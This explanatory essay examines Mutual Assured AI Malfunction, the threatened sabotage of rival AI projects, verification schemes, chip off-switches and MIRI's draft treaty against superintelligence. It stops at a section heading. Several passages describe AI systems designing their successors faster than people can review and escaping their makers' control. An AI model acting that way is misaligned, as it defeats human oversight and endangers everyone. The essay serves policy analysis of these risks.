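# From threatened sabotage to a verified agreement against fully automated AI research

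## Intelligence recursion and the threat of sabotage

Intelligence recursion is a process in which many AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers doing or directing the work. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang used the term in a 2025 paper on what very capable AI would mean for national security. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. They claimed that any major power would try to disable a rival's project rather than let it start a recursion, and that governments would come to expect this of one another. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

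A negotiated agreement could replace the threat of sabotage. States would forgo fully automated AI research and let others verify that they were doing so. This is only a proposal so far. The case for it, like the case for sabotage, starts from a worry about what might happen once AI research no longer needs people.

### How AI systems could take over AI research

In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a machine better than itself, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces today's debate back to him.

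The present version of the argument requires only an AI system that is good at AI research, not a machine that is better at everything. Much of that research is ordinary technical work. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, lists typical tasks: making complex software run more efficiently, designing and testing experiments in model training, and building the interfaces through which people use a model. A great deal of this is software engineering, which AI models already do well.

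Suppose developers build one AI system that matches a top human researcher. Training a person to that level takes decades, but software can be copied immediately, so the developers could run 10,000 copies at once if they had the chips. In a podcast interview, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Hendrycks imagined 100,000 copies working around the clock at 100 times human speed, at a company that had, by his estimate, about 200 human researchers. At that speed, even 10,000 copies would do as much thinking as a million people.

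Progress would speed up by less than a millionfold, though, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a training run takes chips and time however fast the researcher thinks. If a tenth of a project's duration is spent waiting for these runs, cutting the rest to nothing would make the project only ten times faster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have in mind a speed-up of about that size, which would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. The tenfold figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured it.

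It is also unclear whether the gains would compound, as Good expected. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys the research and describes systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. The studies do not yet show that self-improvement reliably accelerates, and they do not settle what larger, unpublished efforts inside AI companies might achieve.

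*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, reserves the term "recursion" for AI research that is "fully autonomous". Companies today use AI to assist their researchers. A person still picks the question, judges the results and decides what to train next, even where AI writes nearly all the code. In a recursion, AI systems make those decisions too. Many arrangements lie between the two, and any ban would have to specify at what point the forbidden activity begins.

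*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American research institute RAND, reports that as of October 2026 AI systems were automating significant parts of AI research, but no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successors. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated with "substantial uncertainty" that Anthropic's models had improved as much in a year as they would earlier have improved in two, mostly because of AI assistance. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic had commissioned the estimate and redacted the most useful evidence for it. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, OpenAI rated a model "High" for AI self-improvement, the first time it had given that rating to a model it was releasing to customers, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2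 Astra and Sol*.

### Two dangers

Superintelligence here means AI far better than the best human experts at practically every intellectual task, including weapons research. If a state reaches it through a recursion and keeps control of it, Hendrycks and Khoja expect that state to pull ahead in military technology in general, which they think matters more than any particular weapon. The worst case for a rival is losing its nuclear deterrent. A nuclear power is safe from attack largely because it could strike back with missiles on submarines and mobile launchers that the attacker cannot find. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks gave two examples of breakthroughs that could end this safety: AI that locates submarines in the ocean, and a missile defence good enough to stop whatever survived a first strike. A state with these breakthroughs would hold what Hendrycks, Schmidt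 and Wang call a strategic monopoly on power.

The other danger is that the state loses control of what it has built. During a recursion, AI systems would be largely free to design their successors, and they would work faster than people could review. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect competition to make this worse, because human oversight slows research to human speed and a country in a race has a reason to drop it. Hendrycks added in the interview that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, by his account the three most cited AI researchers, all think people might lose control of such a process. An AI system that escaped its makers' control would threaten their allies as much as their enemies.

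The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a state's superintelligence endangers its rivals whether the state keeps control of it or loses it. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure those rivals, because a government that feared for its survival would not trust a rival's word. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which they say would not be reassured by American promises.

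All this assumes that a recursion would put one country far ahead. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, doubt it because the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into a large one. If research sped up about tenfold, six months of it would equal five years at the old rate. But the lead would grow that much only if the follower didn't get the same tools in the meantime, which depends on how abruptly automation arrives and how well the leader keeps its secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja also make a more modest argument that is harder to dispute. The heads of leading AI companies say they expect automated research to work, and a government cannot base its security on the hope that they are wrong. For MAIM to start, governments only need to think that a decisive lead is possible.

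### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MAIM is partly advice and partly a forecast that states will threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence whether or not anyone recommends it. The dilemma gives states a motive, and the vulnerabilities of AI projects give them the means. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that advanced AI development depends on data centers too large and too hot to hide easily underground, on companies with lax security, and on a fragile supply chain for chips. They add that intelligence services and military cyber commands need little encouragement, since spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it is already their job.

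Wildeford, Delaney and a third critic, David Abecassis, question whether governments would see the danger early enough to act on it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many analysts in the American security establishment already understand the stakes, and that one should assume their Chinese counterparts do too. This is an inference about what officials know, and Hendrycks and Khoja cite no government that has threatened to sabotage a rival's AI project. In March 2025, Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China thought in these terms.

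The advice aims to make such a standoff less dangerous than it would be if governments improvised. It relies mainly on an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe steps that each side knows in advance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang name espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattack and physical strikes on data centers, and leave any further steps unspecified. The lower steps serve partly as warnings. A government that suffers a limited disruption learns how seriously its rival takes the project and can expect worse if it continues, so it has a chance to stop before anyone resorts to physical strikes. This requires the target to read the disruption as a warning about its AI research and not as the start of a war, so MAIM emphasizes regular talks about what each side would regard as intolerable. The Center for AI Safety also recommends making AI infrastructure more transparent and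 building data centers away from cities, so that an attack on one would be less likely to widen into a general conflict.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. From the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither stood to gain by striking first. This held only while both remained vulnerable. A state with working missile defences could attack and then stop the weakened reply, so building a purely defensive system looked like preparation for war. The two governments therefore agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 to limit such defences to two sites each, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

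Under MAIM, the same reasoning applies to data centers. Each side can disrupt the other's AI projects, so neither can rush to build superintelligence and be confident of finishing. Fortifying a data center against attack is the equivalent of building a missile shield. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their AI development in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

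Beyond this, the parallel with MAD weakens, as Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. Under MAD, a government that is tempted to attack holds back because it fears retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on preventive sabotage, carried out when a rival's project begins to look like an imminent threat and before the rival has done any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which is a closer match than the Cold War. They conclude from the comparison that MAIM, unlike MAD, does not require forces that can survive a first strike. They add that the saboteur need not reveal itself, since a government can fear losing its project without knowing who would destroy it.

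A state that wants to stop a recursion must judge from outside whether one has begun. This is difficult because a recursion is a way of organising work inside a data center, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises this difficulty and argues that no modern deterrence mechanism compares with MAD. Abecassis argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years.

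The penalty is different too. An attacker under MAD risks its cities, whereas an offender under MAIM, as Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues point out, loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would have given up by obeying. A government that sees some chance of succeeding despite the threat may decide it has little to lose by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even against such a government, which would have to spend heavily on protection and might turn to less risky methods than a recursion. If it refused all talks and fortified its sites, they add, its rivals would know what they were facing. This answer is fair as far as it goes, but it relies on sabotage itself rather than the fear of it, and the sabotage would have to work in time. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement with verification,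 which they think the threat will help bring about.

### Red lines, understandings and agreements

A government that wants to stop a rival's recursion can announce a red line, reach a tacit understanding with the rival, or conclude a verified agreement. These create very different obligations, but writers on MAIM sometimes move from one to another without saying so.

A red line is an activity that a state says it will not tolerate in a rival. A state can draw one without the rival's consent. Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as the red line for AI. In their view, disruption would clearly be warranted if a rival state had a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation by themselves. They do not think the line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying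 how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. But Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, would be useless as a threshold because people define it in many ways. A red line also restrains only the rival, so Washington could declare a Chinese recursion intolerable and remain free to start its own.

Under a tacit understanding, each side holds back because it expects the other to, and neither signs anything. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks gives the example of the electricity grid. China could probably take down an American grid, he said, but it does not, and the United States would probably do the same in return. Such restraint can last for years. But it has no agreed text, so the two governments may have different ideas of what it covers and find out only when one does something the other thought was ruled out.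 It works best where a breach is obvious, as a blackout is, but fully automated research could go on for some time before anyone outside noticed.

In a verified agreement, the parties write down what each will refrain from doing, accept the same or matching limits, and agree on how each can check that the others comply. Under the ABM Treaty, for example, each side used its own satellites and other intelligence tools to check the other, both promised not to interfere with those tools, and a standing commission of the two governments discussed doubts about compliance. Hendrycks also mentioned the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another's unarmed observation aircraft fly over their territory. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the more minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while the more stable ones include verification and enforcement.

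These arrangements differ in practice when a government keeps its research within the limits but a rival's intelligence service wrongly concludes that it has not. If there is only a red line, the rival decides by itself whether the line has been crossed, and it has not promised to leave a compliant state alone. Under a tacit understanding, the accused government has no established way to contest the accusation. Under a verified agreement, it can open the suspected data center to inspectors and ask the rival to wait for their findings.

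## The case for sabotage as a route to agreement

A government that opens a data center to inspectors risks giving secrets to a rival, so few would do it without a strong reason. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could be that reason. Hendrycks and Khoja take the idea further and call deterrence an "organic pathway toward cooperation". In their account, governments begin by spying on one another's AI projects and preparing to disable them. Because its own projects are then at risk, each government has a reason to accept inspections that would show they are harmless. If one government cheats, the others can still disable its project.

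### Why voluntary halts would fail

The argument starts from doubt that AI companies will stop voluntarily. In March 2025 Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he did not expect them to, because competition largely determines what they do. Each company has to keep raising money for its next big purchase of chips, and he guessed that this takes more than 90 percent of their effort.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are no more hopeful about governments. A common proposal is for the major powers to pause once AI systems show some dangerous ability, such as expert hacking. But armed forces want such abilities, so discovering one would also give them a reason to continue. A treaty would not help if nobody could check compliance, because each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

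Suppose the United States and China both promise to keep people in charge of AI research. American officials cannot see what Chinese data centers are doing. The United States endangers itself by keeping its promise if China is cheating, and it could gain an advantage by cheating even if China is honest. Chinese officials are in the same position. Both countries may end up breaking the promise even though each would have preferred that both keep it, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

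Inspections would ease the suspicion, but Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would also want a way to "deny" violations, meaning to stop the violator from benefiting. A government that discovered a violation but could only protest would be little safer. This is a strong objection to promises that nobody checks or enforces, but a weaker one to a treaty with its own inspectors and penalties. It also does not show that the penalty has to be sabotage.

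### How vulnerability becomes leverage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect large AI projects to remain vulnerable for some time. They estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars. Adding ten times as many chips later would be very difficult. A rival could sabotage the site during construction or threaten something unrelated to AI. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that secrecy would not work either, because satellites would detect the construction and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared.

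A rival state might sabotage a harmless project if it believes the project is dangerous. From outside, it could mistake an ordinary chatbot's data center for one running fully automated AI research. The owner of the harmless data center therefore has a reason to let the rival inspect it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that the ability to sabotage a project gives a state leverage to demand inspections of it.

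They put no figures on this bargain, but an invented example shows how it would work. Suppose a data center is worth $50 billion, and its owner sees a 4 percent chance each year that a rival will destroy it by mistake. The expected loss is $2 billion a year. If inspections reduced the chance to 1 percent, they would save the owner an average of $1.5 billion a year. They would be worth accepting as long as they cost less than that, including the value of any secrets the inspectors learned.

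The bargain fails if the owner does not believe the threat, because the owner then has no expected loss to reduce. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people do not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, which makes an attack on such a project harder to justify. They expect attitudes to change as officials understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The bargain also fails if inspections do not make an attack much less likely, because a rival that still meant to attack would only learn from them where to aim.

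A refusal to admit inspectors also would not prove much by itself. A government that was hiding a recursion would turn them away, but a government that kept unrelated military secrets in the same building might do the same.

The pressure would apply to the United States as well as its rivals. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article in favour of MAIM, suggests that the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers if China were close to superintelligence, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond similarly to an American attempt. Russia has little chance of building superintelligence first, so it has less to lose from a general halt than the United States or China. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country in this position might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. An agreement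 between the United States and China might therefore have to satisfy Russia too, which would make it harder to negotiate.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will not hurry to build a verification system without a strong cause. They think most states would prefer being able to watch and disrupt one another's projects to an all-out race, and that deterrence could push reluctant states into arrangements that leave all sides better off. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence.

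Hendrycks also draws on the Cold War, telling Frazier and colleagues that once both superpowers had nuclear weapons, they continued to compete but reached agreements and stopped seeking a nuclear monopoly over each other. This shows that rivals can negotiate while each threatens the other. But the leverage argument depends on the threats having brought about the agreements, which the example does not show.

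The same means of sabotage could later enforce an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja think that if governments were ready to disable any project that broke the rules, inspections would let them enforce more detailed limits than a red line against recursion. If recursion proved too close to superintelligence to stop in time, governments could forbid an earlier stage of automation instead. Inspections would help with this because spies would have trouble telling whether a company had automated half of its research or three-quarters, even if they might notice a huge fleet of AI systems working without people.

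### Espionage, verification, sabotage and joint off-switches

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list four measures that could make MAIM more stable: two ways of learning about a project and two ways of disabling it. In each pair, a state can take one measure on its own, while the other requires cooperation.

| | A state acting alone | States acting together |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what a project is doing | Espionage | Verification |
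| Disabling a project | Sabotage | Joint off-switch |

Governments can already spy on AI companies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or the messaging service Slack would be enough to spy on projects at most of them. But a government that steals messages has to interpret them by itself. It may be unable to publish them without revealing how it got them, and if it keeps them secret, the government it suspects cannot correct any misreading.

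Verification produces evidence that both governments have agreed to accept. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on chip locations and inspections of a data center's work by an AI system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that such a system might report only whether the site complies, which would protect the owner's secrets. The accused government would know what the inspectors had found and could explain it. Other countries could also see the finding and would have more reason to trust it than one government's secret intelligence.

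An insider could sabotage a model by tampering with its training data or its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Hackers might corrupt the software that deals with faulty chips, or shut down the cooling. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare the quieter methods to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged the machines Iran used to enrich uranium. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might blame bad luck. The three authors count this as an advantage because it limits the diplomatic damage. But a government that blames a software bug will not learn that its rival objects to the project, which is a drawback if the sabotage is meant as a warning.

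A joint off-switch would let states stop a project by a method they agreed on beforehand. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention it in a parenthesis when they explain how to maintain MAIM, but do not describe how it would work. Elsewhere they propose a measure against chip smuggling that could be adapted for this purpose. Each chip would regularly need a cryptographic signature, a code that only an authorised issuer can produce, and would stop working without it. If a data center's chips needed signatures from two governments, either could halt the work by withholding its own.

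Such a switch would have advantages over sabotage. It could act quickly and leave the hardware intact, and the data center could restart if the accusation proved false. But the governments would have to decide who could use it. If both had to agree to a shutdown, the violator could block it. If either could order one alone, it could shut down the other's commercial AI services during a trade dispute. The violator would also physically possess the chips and might find a way around the signatures, so its rival would probably want to keep other means of stopping the project.

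Governments might well adopt verification before they agreed on a switch, because verification gives a rival less control over their data centers. They would then share evidence about a suspected recursion, while each still decided alone whether to attack. This would prevent some mistakes, but a government that disbelieved the inspectors could still act on its own suspicions. A joint switch would also give both sides a limited response that neither could mistake for the start of a war.

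States might use the cooperative methods alongside the others. Hendrycks and Khoja say that verification could eventually "supplement" espionage and sabotage, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present all four as sources of stability. Under such an agreement, a state that obeyed the rules would still have rivals that spied on it and could disable its projects.

### Limiting what the threat covers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to distinguish dangerous AI projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs consumer services. This is difficult because a company can use the same chips to serve customers and to do research, and saves money by shifting them between the two as demand changes. If research and services shared a building, an attack on the research could also cut off businesses that relied on the services. A company could avoid this by keeping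 its research on separate machines and letting inspectors confirm that the others only served customers. The company would lose some flexibility, but the separation could make an agreement easier to accept at home, since most commercial AI could continue. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that countries could keep competing in robotics, drones and AI chip manufacturing.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take the Open Skies Treaty as a model for openness between rivals. They say its observation flights helped show that neither side was hiding missile deployments. Hendrycks concluded in the interview that countries can sometimes make themselves safer by keeping fewer secrets. He therefore opposed trying to make American AI companies secure against a superpower's spies. He said this would take many years, make the companies less competitive and leave the world less stable.

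An aircraft can photograph a missile launcher, but a picture of a data center's roof does not show what the chips inside are computing. An AI equivalent of the Open Skies Treaty would have to let inspectors or their instruments into the building, which is a much larger concession than allowing overflights. It would also last only as long as the governments wanted it to. The United States left Open Skies in 2020, and Russia left in 2021.

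Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose turning the advice against fortifying data centers into formal understandings, because even a rumour of such work could cause alarm. Governments could probably verify this promise more easily than a ban on recursion, since satellites can detect large excavations. They might therefore agree to it first. But they would have to decide what counts as fortification, because backup power and better network security protect against accidents and criminals but also make sabotage harder. Hendrycks would accept defences that could stop terrorists and thieves but not a superpower, though engineers might not be able to build to that standard.

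### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang intend the standoff to be temporary. States that want the benefits of more capable AI would have a reason to help end the standoff, because they could not develop such AI safely while their rivals remained suspicious.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine states eventually attempting a recursion together, slowly and under the supervision of several countries, which would take few risks and negotiate how to share the benefits. They say any attempt should take place in a controlled environment after extensive preparation, without the competitive pressure that leads people to accept large risks. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that this would be "much later on".

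An agreement on these lines would postpone fully automated research until the parties were ready to allow it. They would need a way to decide when that was. A country falling behind economically could want to start early, while one that feared losing control of the AI could want to wait. The promise to share benefits would matter a great deal to countries unlikely to host the project, since without it they would be helping to create the monopoly they had threatened to prevent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang leave these terms for later negotiation, which is reasonable for something so distant. But governments may be reluctant to sign even a temporary ban without knowing who can end it.

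### What an agreement would still have to settle

The case for sabotage explains why states might want inspections, but it doesn't cover what they would have to declare. A government might list all its advanced chips, only its largest data centers, or the research that its companies do in them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose licences that would record who bought each high-end chip and where it went afterwards, mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The records would go to the authorities of the country that issued the licence, so a rival would need some right to see them. Even then, the records would show who had the chips but not what they were being used for.

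It is also unclear who would inspect. A rival's own officials would have the strongest motive both to find cheating and to steal secrets. An international agency might seem more neutral, and Hendrycks cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, as a precedent for controlling dangerous technology. Yet he expects most progress to come from dealings among the United States, China and Russia, not necessarily through the United Nations. If software did the inspecting, both governments would have to trust it and agree on who could examine it and who could overrule it.

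What counts as a breach is also unsettled. Hendrycks and Khoja defend an inexact red line by pointing out that laws often use loose words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. They consider tax law, which mostly avoids such words, unusually fragile. Their comparison leaves out the courts, which decide what "reasonable" means when people disagree. Two rival governments have no such court unless they create one. If AI systems ran a company's experiments for a month while one employee spent ten minutes a day approving their plans, one government could call this a recursion and the other could call it supervised research.

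The hardest term to settle may be when a state should withdraw its threat. The other side gains little by complying if the state can still sabotage any project that worries it, but a state that gives up the means of sabotage loses what Hendrycks and Khoja rely on to enforce the agreement. As a compromise, each state could keep the means but promise to use them only if inspectors find a violation or the other side refuses to let them in. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not spell out such a promise, and a state that had just shown how easily it could disable its rival's data centers might struggle to convince the rival that it would keep one.

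## The case for a treaty with its own verification and enforcement

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang leave most of an agreement's terms for later negotiation. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, wrote a full set of terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft treaty articles and the reasoning behind each. One of the four, David Abecassis, has also criticized MAIM.

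The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would halt nearly all progress in general-purpose AI, whether by people or machines, until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. They want it this broad because they think superintelligence would endanger everyone, including the country that built it, since nobody knows how to make such a system do what its makers intend. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the treaty. They add that a government could support the halt for other reasons, such as fear that a rival's AI would upset the military balance.

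### A coalition led by two governments

An Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, would govern the treaty and could make new decisions only if both agreed. A technical body under the Council would track chips, check what data centers did with them and rule on which research was allowed. Its head could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments accepted it.

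An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It proposed a 15-member council that would decide most matters by majority vote. Scher and colleagues switched to a council of two, the United States and China, because no agreement would work without both countries and a small group can change the rules quickly. As a result, either country could block a decision aimed at it.

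Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to follow the two powers into the treaty. Members could own and use large numbers of AI chips under supervision, while countries outside the treaty would have great difficulty buying any. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state, so the draft suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound without signing, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

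### Limits on chips and training

The draft controls AI mainly through chips because they are expensive physical objects that come from few sources. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make nearly all the main processors in AI chips. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a declared data center.

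The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Any cluster with the capacity of more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could enter. Companies could still own the chips and use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every such cluster, but Scher and colleagues expect the smallest ones to take two years. In their own timetable, authorities would register clusters of over 10,000 H100s on the first day and those of over 100 by day 100. Most chips are in large clusters, so these early steps would cover most of the world's capacity, but governments would probably miss the treaty's deadline for the rest.

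The draft treaty limits training by a different measure, the total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. Developers could use up to 10²² FLOP without approval and would need approval for between 10²² and 10²⁴. The draft prohibits training above 10²⁴. The ceiling for further training of an existing model is lower, at 10²³, because many models already exceed the main limit and anyone can download some of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the main limit.

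The limit of 16 chips follows from these numbers. If they ran efficiently, 16 H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster of that size would be a slow way to cheat. A data center with 100,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. Inspectors at a large site would therefore have to count the chips and monitor what they were doing.

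A developer that wanted to train a model in the middle range would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing before training began. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, since an unfamiliar method might be evidence of forbidden research. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause training if the model's abilities seemed worrying. It could also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

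These rules would give the American and Chinese governments a veto over each other's medium-sized AI projects. Inspectors from either country could hold up a model from the other's companies for commercial reasons. The threat of retaliation might discourage such abuse, but the draft creates no independent body that could overrule an unreasonable refusal.

### Why the draft restricts more than automated research

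If states banned only fully automated research, people could keep making AI more capable. Scher and colleagues think this would defeat the purpose, partly because better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in a week, without approval and within the treaty's limits on computation.

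Progress could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold by itself. Inspectors might get no warning of another such invention. A wholly different approach to AI might need few chips from the start, which would make counting chips of little use.

Restricting research without limiting computation would fail because companies could apply known methods on a larger scale. Scher said in his talk that if a treaty stopped only one, AI would continue to advance through the other, often unpredictably.

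A ban on recursion alone would also let companies train a model able to do all of AI research and sell its services for other work. Thousands of copies might then be running in commercial data centers, and a government or company could start a recursion just by giving some of them different instructions. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before such a model exists. They think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that nobody is using an existing one for forbidden research.

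This is Scher and colleagues' best argument against a narrow ban, but their own draft treaty has since become weaker in the same respect. They wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by being run. Sarma and colleagues reported that by October 2026, AI systems were automating significant parts of AI research. A treaty that took effect now would therefore have to monitor how people used existing models, which Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid. It would still have an advantage over a narrow ban, because its limits on training would slow the arrival of more capable models.

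Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research: major improvements in training general-purpose AI, methods of training across many scattered sites, better AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. It has no separate rule on automated research. Because it defines forbidden research by subject, it would apply equally to people and AI systems, and nobody would have to decide how much human supervision was enough.

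The earlier version, *Article VIII* in If Anyone Builds It, restricted any improvement to the methods behind leading models. The later draft covers only those that would "significantly" increase the models' abilities or "dramatically" reduce the computation they need. This leaves more science legal, but researchers may not know how important an idea is until they have tested it. The technical body would rule on doubtful cases and could permit some of the restricted work under supervision.

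Checking the research ban would also be harder than counting chips. The draft proposes interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a small group with ordinary computers might develop a new approach unnoticed. In his talk, Scher called this one of the plan's weak points.

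### Enforcement and the use of force

Under Article XI of the draft, a government that suspected another of cheating would notify it, and the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The accuser could then ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. If the council ordered one, the host would have 24 hours under Article X to open the site. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

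Article XII defines Protective Actions to include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military attacks on AI hardware. A member could use them against any state, signatory or not, on credible evidence that the state was developing superintelligence or was about to. Under Article II, anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence, so proof of one large illegal training run might be enough to justify an attack.

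Article XII also restrains the attacker. Except in an emergency, the attacker would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to use no more force than necessary, explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and stop once the danger was over. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions, and the council would review each one afterwards.

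A state could not avoid the treaty's restrictions by withdrawing. Article XV requires a year's notice, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face Protective Actions after it left. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a determined state might not cooperate. North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

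The legal basis for attacking a country that had never signed is doubtful. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force before an attack, and a training run is very different from the usual examples. Members could promise not to retaliate against one another, but that promise would not bind an outsider.

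The treaty would keep the threat of sabotage and add rules for using it. MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the draft from May 2026, presents the treaty as a way to avoid military conflict by giving governments alternatives, but acknowledges their right to carry out narrow attacks if those fail. Scher and colleagues are more direct, calling deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". One advantage they see in gathering chips in declared facilities is that other states could disable them more easily.

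The rules would still be better than a threat alone. A state would know in advance which activities could provoke an attack, and other states would have promised in writing to attack only if they had evidence of a violation.

The procedures could easily fail between the United States and China, however. Suppose American intelligence suspects that a Chinese military site contains a secret data center. The council can order an inspection only by consensus, so China could block it. Article XII does not require the council's approval for an attack, so the United States could decide that it had credible evidence and destroy the site. When the council reviewed the attack, the United States could block any finding against itself. Each government would decide for itself whether to use force against the other, much as it would under MAIM. The earlier version would have let a majority of the 15 members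 order the inspection, but a great power might have refused to sign on those terms.

Article VII allows the council to have remote off-switches in declared chips, but under the same rule an accused council member could block their use. Scher and colleagues also describe switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's chips, but they leave these out of the draft because they prefer what they call minimal deterrence.

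Sabotage might also fail to stop a violator. In a post about countries outside the treaty, MIRI says that a state might rush to build superintelligence if it expected to finish before others could intervene. Other states would probably try to sabotage the project, but if they were unsure of succeeding, they might abandon the treaty and join the race. Rehman and his colleagues make a similar objection to MAIM, and putting the threat of sabotage into a treaty does not answer it. The draft treaty relies on inspections and chip limits to make such a rush slow and easy to see.

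### The costs, and the case for a smaller treaty

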